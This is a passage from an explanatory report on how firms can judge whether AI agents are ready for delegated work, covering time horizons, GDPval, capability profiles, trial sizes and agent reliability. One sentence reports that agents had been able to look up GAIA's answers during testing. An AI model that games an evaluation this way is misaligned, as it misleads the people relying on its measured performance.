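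The people in METR's timings are also new to each project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. At those ratios, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an experienced employee between one and a half and five and a half hours. The sample was small, but the reasoning applies to any firm that compares an AI system's horizon with its own staff's timesheets.

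METR lists other limits. Horizons vary between kinds of work, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers areas such as self-driving and computer use, with data that are often less robust than for software. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and results that a computer can't score. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it.

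The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence of how well a model would do a job whose results nobody can check quickly.

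Naam (2026) makes a stronger complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam got the benchmark horizons by converting scores on a different index into METR's units. Some of the tasks that staff handed over may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. Even if the ratios are five times too high, a deployer who assumed the benchmark horizon applied to her own tasks would delegate far too much.

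Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic timing error as large as the differences between people would shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would therefore matter less for forecasting the trend than for choosing which tasks to delegate this month, which depends on the current horizon.

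### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Software tasks are convenient because a program can check them. To cover other work, OpenAI built GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task went through about five reviews. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or presentation that the expert produced.

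For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared and ranked unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, as good as or better than the human expert's. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

AI agents do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025. Graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. *DAYJOB* (2026), a later benchmark of professional work, reports that the best agent's automation rate on the index is 2.5%.

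| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts' own jobs | Paid freelance projects |
| Typical results | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, animations, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Graders' question | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept it? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both scores come from 2025 models, and current agents would probably do much better. The gap between the scores is still useful because the models came from the same few months.

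Stricter grading can't explain most of the gap, since satisfying a client isn't obviously harder than matching an expert with 14 years' experience. The work differs much more than the grading does. A freelance animation or building design requires specialized software and many files that fit together, and the client may reject the whole project because one file won't open. If a project had twenty independent parts and an agent got each right 83% of the time, only 2.4% of its projects would be entirely right. GDPval's tasks are also shorter than the average suggests. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that the median for the 220 public tasks is 2.34 hours of expert time and one reference file.

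The GDPval paper acknowledges that its test gives the model the full context in one request, whereas in real jobs people often have to find out what the task is. Removing context lowered performance. The index avoids some of this simplification because its projects come from real transactions, but freelance clients also send out work that a stranger can do from a written brief. Little in either test depends on knowing the firm.

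To use the delegation threshold, the manager with the supplier contracts needs to know how often the result is good enough for her purpose. She might reasonably think her job is closer to GDPval, since it ends in a table, but GDPval's graders weren't asked that question, and its win rate isn't a success rate. A table that beats an employee's for clarity may still have a wrong date in row 17. An entirely correct table may also lose because its formatting is ugly, and GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors.

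### Ratings from people who do the work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers by 41 language models to text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see it. A rating of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits.

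Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. Both success and the effect of task length varied by job family. The last column below shows how far success falls from 60% when a task takes ten times as long.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Fall for a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | No clear change |
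| Personal care and service | 65.5% | About 10 points |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | About 3 points |
| Management | 56.0% | About 7 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | About 7 points |
| Legal | 49.8% | No clear change |

The repair figure covers only the written part of the job, such as drafting a maintenance report. The researchers found no statistically clear link between length and success in 11 of the 22 families, though several of those had few ratings.

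Across all families, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by only 6.6 points. When Mertens and colleagues ran their analysis on METR's data, the slope was four times as steep, which would mean a fall of about 26 points from the same starting point. They checked two possible explanations, METR's very short tasks and errors in reported times, and concluded that neither was likely to account for the difference. They think the kind of work matters more, because METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, with one bug to find or one known method to implement.

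A flat curve makes a time horizon almost useless for deciding what to delegate. On METR's curves, a task has to be about five times shorter for success to rise from 50% to 80%, while at the average slope in this study it would have to be more than 100,000 times shorter. Mertens and colleagues also prefer not to measure progress by doubling times, because a small improvement on a flat curve lengthens the horizon enormously. The horizon in their study doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, while success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and the autumn of 2025.

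These ratings probably overstate the models' abilities. Every task came with all the information needed, no model had to open a file or ask a question, and the researchers had selected tasks where a language model looked likely to save time. Raters judged whether an answer looked usable, without acting on it. In the BCG experiment, graders found AI users' arguments more coherent even when those users recommended the wrong brand, and some of the 60% may likewise be coherent but wrong. However, a 700-word limit may have lowered the models' ratings on tasks that needed longer answers.

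### Whether long tasks are difficult tasks

On METR's tasks, AI systems succeed less often when the task takes people longer. On the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used, ChatGPT 3.5's success had no relation to how hard people found them. The first result seems to support using human difficulty to predict AI performance, while the second seems to discredit it.

Dreyfuss and Raux defined difficulty as the share of people who got a problem wrong, while METR uses the time taken by people who got it right. Copying forty dates from forty contracts takes a long time but is easy, whereas spotting the trick in a one-line puzzle may be quick but hard. METR's timing leaves out failed human attempts, so it doesn't reflect how many people fail. If only one programmer in five solves a problem, and does so in an hour, METR counts it as no longer than a problem that all five solve in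 an hour. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, taking the failures into account raised the AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%.

How well human time predicts difficulty for AI also depends on the range of task lengths tested. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A multiple-choice mathematics problem takes minutes at most. If METR had tested only tasks that short, it might also have found that human effort predicted very little.

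Longer tasks may be harder for AI systems because they have more steps that depend on each other, so an early mistake is more likely to spoil later work. That would explain why length matters for debugging a program but hardly at all for writing a 600-word answer, which a model produces in one go however long a person would need. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different systems, and nobody has yet recorded human time, human failure and AI success on the same broad set of workplace tasks. For now, a manager has better reason to be cautious about a long chain of dependent steps than about a task her staff merely find hard.

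### Building a test for one job

Public benchmarks can help a firm choose which systems to try, but the firm has to test for itself whether one of them can do a particular job. The manager with the contracts could run that test in a week or two.

Before she sees any results, she should write down what counts as one task and what counts as success. One contract is a sensible unit, and success might mean getting both the renewal date and the notice period right, including any amendments. She should then draw contracts at random from the last few months. Recent contracts reflect her current work, and a model can't have memorized private documents written after its training ended. If she chose by hand, she would tend to pick tidy, memorable examples, as vendors do in demonstrations. The agent should get the same folder, instructions and tools it will have in use.

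A random sample may contain very few of the contracts that could cost her most, so she should add extra ones and weight the results afterwards to match her real mix of contracts. Suppose she tests 100 typed contracts and 100 scans with handwritten amendments, and the agent gets 99 and 79 right. The raw score is 89%. But if only a fifth of her real contracts are scans, the expected score in use is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79%, or 95%. She should keep the separate scores as well as the weighted one, so she can decide which contracts to hold back from the agent. She should also include a few contracts with a missing page, which the agent should report.

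To grade the agent's work, two people who haven't seen its output can each work out the correct dates and then settle their disagreements. Tasks without a single right answer need blind comparison, with AI and human work mixed together and the labels removed. The text itself can still reveal which work is the AI's. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name. Putting everything into one template helps, as long as presentation isn't part of what she wants to judge.

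Some of her staff should do some of the same contracts under ordinary conditions, without knowing which ones she will check. Otherwise she may reject an agent for making errors in 4% of contracts when her own team makes them in 6%. She should compare the agent with the people who would otherwise do the work. METR's contractors and maintainers differed so much in speed that the choice of comparison group could determine whether the AI or the humans looked better.

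### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose the agent gets all 20 contracts in a small trial right. If its true failure rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

An agent that fails on one contract in twenty would pass a trial of 20 without a mistake 36% of the time, so the result is much less reassuring than it looks. To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be, we look for the value of *f* at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

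(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

According to the statistical rule of three, *n* trials without a failure exclude failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For 20 trials, the approximation gives 15% and the exact formula 14%. For 300 trials, both give 1%.

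The manager can use the same formula to work out how many successes in a row she needs to be 95% confident that the agent meets her threshold.

| Cost of an undetected error (*a*) | Delegation threshold | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 19 | 95% | 59 |
| 99 | 99% | 299 |

Five trials are enough for work where mistakes do little harm. Where mistakes are serious, even one failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the agent's failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and she would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. But if her staff do no better and she can't avoid the risk, the agent's most likely failure rate may matter more to her than the worst plausible one, in which case she can run fewer trials.

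The trials must also be independent. If forty contracts share one supplier's template, the agent may succeed on all of them or fail on all of them, which makes them little more than one trial. Running the agent repeatedly on the same contract is a poor test of the whole folder for a similar reason. In METR's data, all of a system's attempts at a given task ended the same way 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the attempts had been independent given the task's length.

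The rule applies separately to each kind of task she wants to delegate. If the system made no errors on 300 contracts, 60 of them scans, she could rule out a failure rate above 1% for that mix, but only one above about 5% for scans alone. If an unwanted renewal costs her 99 times what a correct entry saves, she would need 299 scans without an error before she could delegate scans with the same confidence.

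## Predicting results on untested tasks from capability profiles

Suppose the manager's agent has read 299 scanned contracts without an error, and then her firm buys a competitor. The competitor's supplier contracts are in German, and many refer to a master agreement in another folder. Her test included no contracts like these. She could run a new test, but unfamiliar work will keep arriving, and no set of tests can cover every combination of difficulties a system will meet.

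Prunty and colleagues illustrate an alternative with the high jump. An athlete's 85% success rate is a poor guide to her next attempt, because it depends on how high the bar was each time. If she can clear at most two metres, anyone can predict that she will fail at three, even if she has never tried it. This prediction requires knowing her ability and the height of the bar, measured on the same scale. For an office task, it requires a capability profile, which gives an estimated level for each underlying ability. It also requires knowing what level of each ability the task demands. People do something similar informally when they assume a colleague has a single level of ability and judge which tasks he can do.

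### How ADeLe rates questions and models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turned this idea into a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand a question makes, from level 0 (none) to level 5 or above. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth measure is the chance of guessing wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

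The levels are meant to reflect difficulty for people. In the supplement to the version published in *Nature* under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that a group of 10^*l* people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer a level *l* question. By the rule of three, this means about 3 people in 100 could answer a level 2 question and 3 in 10,000 a level 4 question. The rubrics seem to follow this definition only loosely. For example, the 2025 paper suggests level 4 for a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out, which most children can solve by the time they start school.

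Experts would take too long to rate thousands of questions, so the researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on final ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The ratings showed that many benchmarks test more than the ability their names suggest. For example, a civil service exam presented as a test of logical reasoning also required a good deal of several other abilities.

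Nearly every question makes several demands, so measuring one ability at a time is difficult. Testing every combination of levels on 19 scales would take about 600 trillion questions. For each ability, Zhou and colleagues instead keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They calculate the share a model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

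Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and got 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions right. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its average score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

An ability of 4.3 means the model fails half of the questions at that level, so it has the same drawback as a time horizon measured at 50% success. A manager with a 95% delegation threshold needs to know the model's probability of success on a particular task. The two measures are closely related, since one of the 18 scales is the logarithm of the time a person would need.

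### How well the ratings predict new answers

To estimate that probability, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using only the 19 numbers attached to each question. They compared this method with two that used the question's text. One represented the words as numbers that capture their meaning, and the other used a small language model trained for the purpose. They tested all three methods on new questions from familiar tasks, and on tasks and entire benchmarks left out of the training.

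In the table, the first number in each cell is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50. The second number is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. Both numbers are averages weighted toward the stronger models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
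|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84; 1.1 | 0.81; 2.2 | 0.75; 3.7 |
| Trained language model | 0.84; 4.3 | 0.79; 7.5 | 0.69; 12.1 |
| Word meanings | 0.81; 3.2 | 0.74; 4.7 | 0.48; 11.4 |

A model's average score, the figure buyers usually see, assigns every question the same probability of success, so it can't separate likely successes from likely failures. On familiar tasks, the trained language model separated them as well as the demand ratings did. The ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where the predictor based on word meanings did slightly worse than guessing, probably because it had learned links between topics and success that held only for the old questions.

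A gap of 3.7 points hardly matters to someone whose delegation threshold is 50%. But at a threshold of 99%, she can accept only one failure in 100, and a prediction 3.7 points too high would mean almost five failures. The gap is an average over all predictions, so it may be smaller for the tasks she would delegate, where the predictor is most confident.

The predictions also got worse for the models most like today's. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, the first number fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on unfamiliar material mainly because their questions cover too few of the possible combinations of demands. For the strongest models, they also point to a shortage of very hard questions. o1 got 84% of all the questions right and still had a fair chance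 at level 5, so there were few failures to show where its limits are, and newer models will have even fewer. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which applies ADeLe to more recent models, cautions that its estimates are less reliable for the most capable ones because it has no questions above level 5.

Some of the predictive power may also come from features that exams have and work doesn't. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor did fairly well using only how unusual, long and guessable each question was. They see this as a fault in existing benchmarks, which make questions easier or harder without changing the ability being tested. A worker looking for the renewal date in a supplier contract isn't given four dates to choose from, so a predictor that relies on guessability would lose some accuracy at work.

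The ADeLe results partly support using human difficulty to predict AI performance, although it failed to predict ChatGPT 3.5's answers to school mathematics problems. ADeLe's levels describe difficulty for people, and models generally succeeded less often as demands rose on most of the scales. Human difficulty may have been a better guide in ADeLe because ADeLe separates different kinds of difficulty, or because its questions cover a much wider range.

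### From abilities to jobs

Prunty and colleagues adapted ADeLe for employers. Most of their 18 capabilities are ones that employers take for granted in adults, such as remembering events, planning, finding one's way and recognising emotions. A task's demand on each capability runs from level 0 to level 5. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, but only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. For example, solving a Sudoku alone is level 0 for reasoning about other people's minds, while realising that someone hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside is level 1.

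Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, independently rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on the capabilities each question needs. Their ratings barely agreed on two capabilities, staying focused and remembering to do something planned, so the researchers dropped both. The missing capabilities may matter if the manager tells the agent to set unclear contracts aside and return to them at the end. The same questions tended to need many of the other 16 capabilities, which made them hard to measure separately, so the researchers merged them into eight.

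They then estimated profiles for three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini). One unit in the table is one level of demand.

| Capability | Average | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 5.6 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Understanding people | 4.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Language | 4.0 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
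| Remembering events | 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning about causes and uses | 1.2 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Object permanence | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average level, and its largest lead was in planning, where it reached 4.3 and the next system reached 2.4. But it was the weakest of the six systems at remembering events. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the lowest average, was the best at object permanence, which here means realising that people and things continue to exist and matter when they are out of sight. A buyer who knew only the overall ranking would have missed both exceptions. The highest levels are partly extrapolation, because no question in the final set demanded level 5 of any capability and few demanded level 4.

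To learn what jobs require, the researchers also surveyed 410 employees in six occupational domains: warehousing; manufacturing and repair; data and programming; administration; customer service, marketing and HR; and hospitality and sales. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper by choosing five capabilities and dividing 100 points among them. For nearly every activity, employees gave the most points to planning, factual memory, working memory, language and memory for learned skills.

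A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability levels, weighted by these points. Because the weights were so similar across activities, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18, scoring about 4.1 to 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash was always second, at 3.3 to 4.1, and the other four scored between 1.7 and 3.4. Average suitability across the six systems was highest for administrative record-keeping (3.5) and research (3.3), and lowest for long-term planning (2.5) and using tools (2.4).

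A system can get a high suitability score for an activity it can't do. According to the employees in customer service, marketing and HR, the six systems were best suited to using tools, with a score of 3.8. The survey defined this as using physical tools or machines, but none of the systems has hands. Probably only a few people in that group chose the activity, so the weights may be unreliable. But a larger survey wouldn't solve the problem, because the score doesn't measure whether a system can do the job at all.

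### How a high average can hide a disabling weakness

The employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the job requires. If the manager gives language 40 points out of 100 for reading contracts, she hasn't specified how well the agent must read. Prunty and colleagues therefore describe suitability as a way to compare systems and warn that it isn't a probability of success.

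They do compare capabilities with demands when they estimate a system's profile from its test results. For each capability that a question needs, they subtract the demand from the system's level to get a margin. If a constant that all the systems share is set to zero, their rule becomes

probability of success = 1 / (1 + average of e^(−margin)).

If a capability falls well short of what the task demands, its margin is negative, which makes its term large and the probability of success low, even if every other capability easily meets its demand.

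Suppose the manager is choosing between two systems to read the German contracts. The contracts' terms often depend on a master agreement that is no longer in view, so the job requires level 3 for keeping track of things out of sight and level 2 for everything else. The levels and weights below are invented.

| | Weight | Demand | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 40% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
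| Remembering facts | 30% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Planning | 20% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Keeping track of things out of sight | 10% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Suitability score** | | | **4.6** | **4.0** |
| **Probability of success** | | | **35%** | **84%** |

System A has the higher suitability score but would fail on about two contracts in three. Its weakness barely lowers the average because that capability has a weight of only 10%. A minimum level for each capability would have ruled out System A.

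These probabilities depend on how the demands combine. If strengths could fully make up for weaknesses, only the average margin would matter, and both systems, with an average of 1.75, would succeed about 85% of the time. Prunty and colleagues think that how far strengths can compensate depends on the task. Someone who forgets what he meant to do can compensate by planning carefully, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned how.

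They chose their rule, which lies between full compensation and a strict weakest link, by simulating 20 artificial systems with known capabilities. The estimated capability levels correlated with the true ones at 0.84 on average. But the same rule had generated the simulated answers, so this shows only that the method works if real tasks follow the rule, which the researchers acknowledge they have not yet tested.

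Setting minimum levels would also be harder than the high-jump example implies. The researchers could estimate a system's overall strength only by comparing it with the others in the same analysis. Unlike heights in metres, all the levels could shift when systems were added or removed, so a manager couldn't set a minimum of 3 this year and apply it to a new set of systems next year.

### Language models as raters, and the lack of job results

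Using a language model to rate questions meant for language models looks circular. If the rater fails to detect that a question depends on an amendment, it may rate the question as easy, and other models may fail it for the same reason. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies criteria written by human experts, and that other studies have found models agree well with people on this task. They also used raters from two companies, though one rater, Gemini 3 Flash, was among the systems they profiled.

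Zhou and colleagues' stronger defence is that the ratings predicted success on benchmarks the predictor hadn't been trained on. GPT-4o produced the ratings and was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. This is probably not because it rated its own test, since its results were also the easiest to predict for the two predictors that didn't use its ratings. Good predictions don't prove that each scale measures the ability it is named after, which matters if an employer wants to know why a system fails.

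Another objection is that both groups tested models on written questions, without the tools and instructions they would have at work. Prunty and colleagues agree that their profiles describe bare models, and point out that other software can make up for a weakness. For example, a program that keeps track of events in the background can substitute for object permanence. If the manager's agent automatically opened the master agreement beside each contract, System A's weakness might not matter. Missing context can also make a system fail at a task its profile suggests it can do, and no profile shows whether the agent has access to that folder.

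The jobs may also require different abilities from an AI system than from a person. The employees described what a person needs. Prunty and colleagues note that human programmers rely on planning and learned skills, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. Programming ranked only eleventh of the 18 activities for suitability, although it is one of the most established uses of AI. Only about 20 people rated it, so chance may also partly explain the low score.

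Nobody has yet checked these suitability scores against results on the job, which is the most important gap. Zhou and colleagues tested their predictions on benchmark questions, and Prunty and colleagues say that only results from actual use can show where their account of job requirements fails. They compare their method to aptitude tests, which can shorten a list of candidates but don't replace a probationary period. Personnel research supports that caution, since signs of general ability predict people's job performance only weakly.

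A profile can still make a direct test more useful by showing where to look for failures. A manager who learned that a system was weak at object permanence could add contracts whose terms depend on a document the system had read much earlier. She could also have the contracts rated for their demands. Prunty and colleagues recommend this in principle because it would put the work and the system on the same scale. They considered it impractical across a whole organisation, but it would be much more practical for forty contracts.

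### Profiling people on the same scale

If people had profiles on the same scale, a firm could compare an employee and an AI system for each part of a job. Prunty and colleagues see this as the most important extension of their work, but the present set of questions is too long for people to take. At one minute per question, it would take a person about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. A short test would have to estimate someone's abilities partly from how other people's answers are related, as ordinary psychological tests do. Zhou and colleagues note that a single odd question can distort the result of a 50-question test.

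The questions would also have to be harder. In the set that Prunty and colleagues used, 97% of the demands on language were at levels 1 and 2. Most adults would probably do well on these, so we would learn little from their results about who is better at reading a difficult contract. The researchers based the levels on intuitive estimates of how many people could meet each demand, and they still need to check those estimates against people's actual results.

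Even then, the same score might mean different things for a human worker and an AI system. A language model could solve a written puzzle about directions but be unable to guide a forklift, while a warehouse worker who does badly on the puzzle could still never get lost among the shelves. Researchers would have to show that a given score predicts success at work equally well for both before a firm could use it to choose between them.

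## Repeated runs and the system's own account of its limits

Even a good estimate of an agent's success rate doesn't show whether it will repeat a particular success. If the new employee reads contract 17 correctly on Monday, his manager can expect him to do so again on Tuesday, but an AI agent may get it wrong the second time, even with the same model and instructions.

Part of the reason is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. Users of some models can switch this off, but the results still vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that small rounding differences remain, and that these can depend on how busy the server is. An agent takes many steps, so one different word near the start may lead it to open a different file.

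### Two ways to be right 80% of the time

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times and calculated what they call outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the task scores

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes, or always fails, scores 1. A task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0.

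Suppose one agent always passes the same eight tasks out of ten, and another has an 80% chance on every task.

| | Same 8 of 10 every time | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks passed at least once in five runs | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Tasks passed in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of repeating a success | 100% | 80% |

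A benchmark that reports only average success gives both agents the same score. But only the first agent has a capability boundary that the manager can learn. Once she knows it, she can keep the two tasks that agent fails for her staff. With the second agent, every task carries the same one-in-five risk of failure.

The last row of the table shows how much one success proves. If *m* is the average success rate and *C* is the outcome consistency, the chance that an agent would repeat a success on the same task is

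1 − (1 − *C*) / (4*m*).

This is the average chance of two successes in a row, divided by the average chance of one success. For the second agent it is 80%, the same as before the manager saw anything.

One advantage of inconsistency is that she can detect it. If she runs the second agent three times on each contract and the runs are independent, all three answers will be right 51% of the time and all three wrong less than 1% of the time. If she accepted only unanimous answers, at least 98% of them would be correct, and she could read the other contracts herself. Repetition would not help with the first agent, because it would enter the same wrong date each time.

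Perfect consistency across repeated runs doesn't show which new contracts an agent will fail, and a user doesn't need the same contract read twice. To use a consistent agent well, she has to work out what its failures have in common, such as handwritten amendments, and recognize that feature in a contract the agent hasn't read yet.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues took their wider definition of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long distinguished reliability from average performance. The definition has four dimensions.

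| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gets the same result in a similar way and at a similar cost | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Copes with reworded instructions, new data formats and failing tools | Five rewordings, altered formats and simulated faults |
| Predictability | States a confidence that matches its results | A rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
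| Safety | Breaks few rules, and does little harm when it does | A language model's review of each run |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code.

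### How reliability moved as accuracy rose

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results averaged over the two benchmarks, with accuracy ranging from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

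These ranges are hard to compare, since a rise of 0.1 in reliability and a rise of ten points in accuracy are not the same amount of progress. More accurate agents were also generally more reliable, partly because of how the scores are calculated. An agent that always claimed to be 100% confident would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. For an agent with accuracy *m*, outcome consistency can't fall below (2*m* − 1)², which is 0.81 at 95% accuracy. Both scores can therefore rise with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at judging its own work or repeating its successes, so the overall reliability score may overstate the progress.

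An agent can score high on consistency and still be inaccurate. The least accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, probably because it kept failing the same tasks. An agent four times as accurate scored 0.69. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

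Two OpenAI models illustrate this change. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.83 for GPT-5.5, released four months later. Measuring consistency over five runs slightly overstates it, because the runs can agree by luck. Corrected for this, the formula gives GPT-5.2 about an 89% chance of repeating a success and GPT-5.5 about 93%. GPT-5.5 failed about half as often overall, but its risk of failing a task it had just completed was only about a third lower, at 7% compared with 11%. These figures are rough because they come from 26 tasks.

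Consistency also depends on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for overall consistency on τ-bench, a measure that covers its methods and costs as well as its results. Princeton's *Agent* page lists the same model at 0.61 on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended and websites can change between runs.

Robustness scores were high except when the researchers reworded the instructions, adding the typing errors and abbreviations that real users produce. With the reworded instructions, even the most reliable agent in the tracker lost about a sixth of its successes, averaged over the two benchmarks. Most agents handled failing tools well, but that test was mild. In the published procedure, the testing software interferes with a fifth of calls and then retries those calls up to three times, so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent.

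Some widely quoted figures from this project are out of date. The February 2026 draft reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, using a formula that gave zero to any task unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. The researchers also found that agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers, and they blocked this for the final version.

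In *New Paper*, an essay about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give reasons why they could be wrong about how much this matters. If an agent became accurate enough, its remaining errors might not matter, however unpredictable they were. They think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% where the stakes are high and nobody checks the work. They also concede that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the trend continued in a straight line, though they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The newest models in the study date from May 2026, so the study can't show how much today's leading agents have improved.

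### What calibration measures

Suppose two agents each read 100 contracts, state how confident they are in each result, and get 79 right.

| | Stated confidence | Contracts | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| | 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| | 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Agent B | 79% | 100 | 79 | 79% |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Agent B is perfectly calibrated. Agent A is overconfident in every group, by an average of 7 percentage points when weighted by group size.

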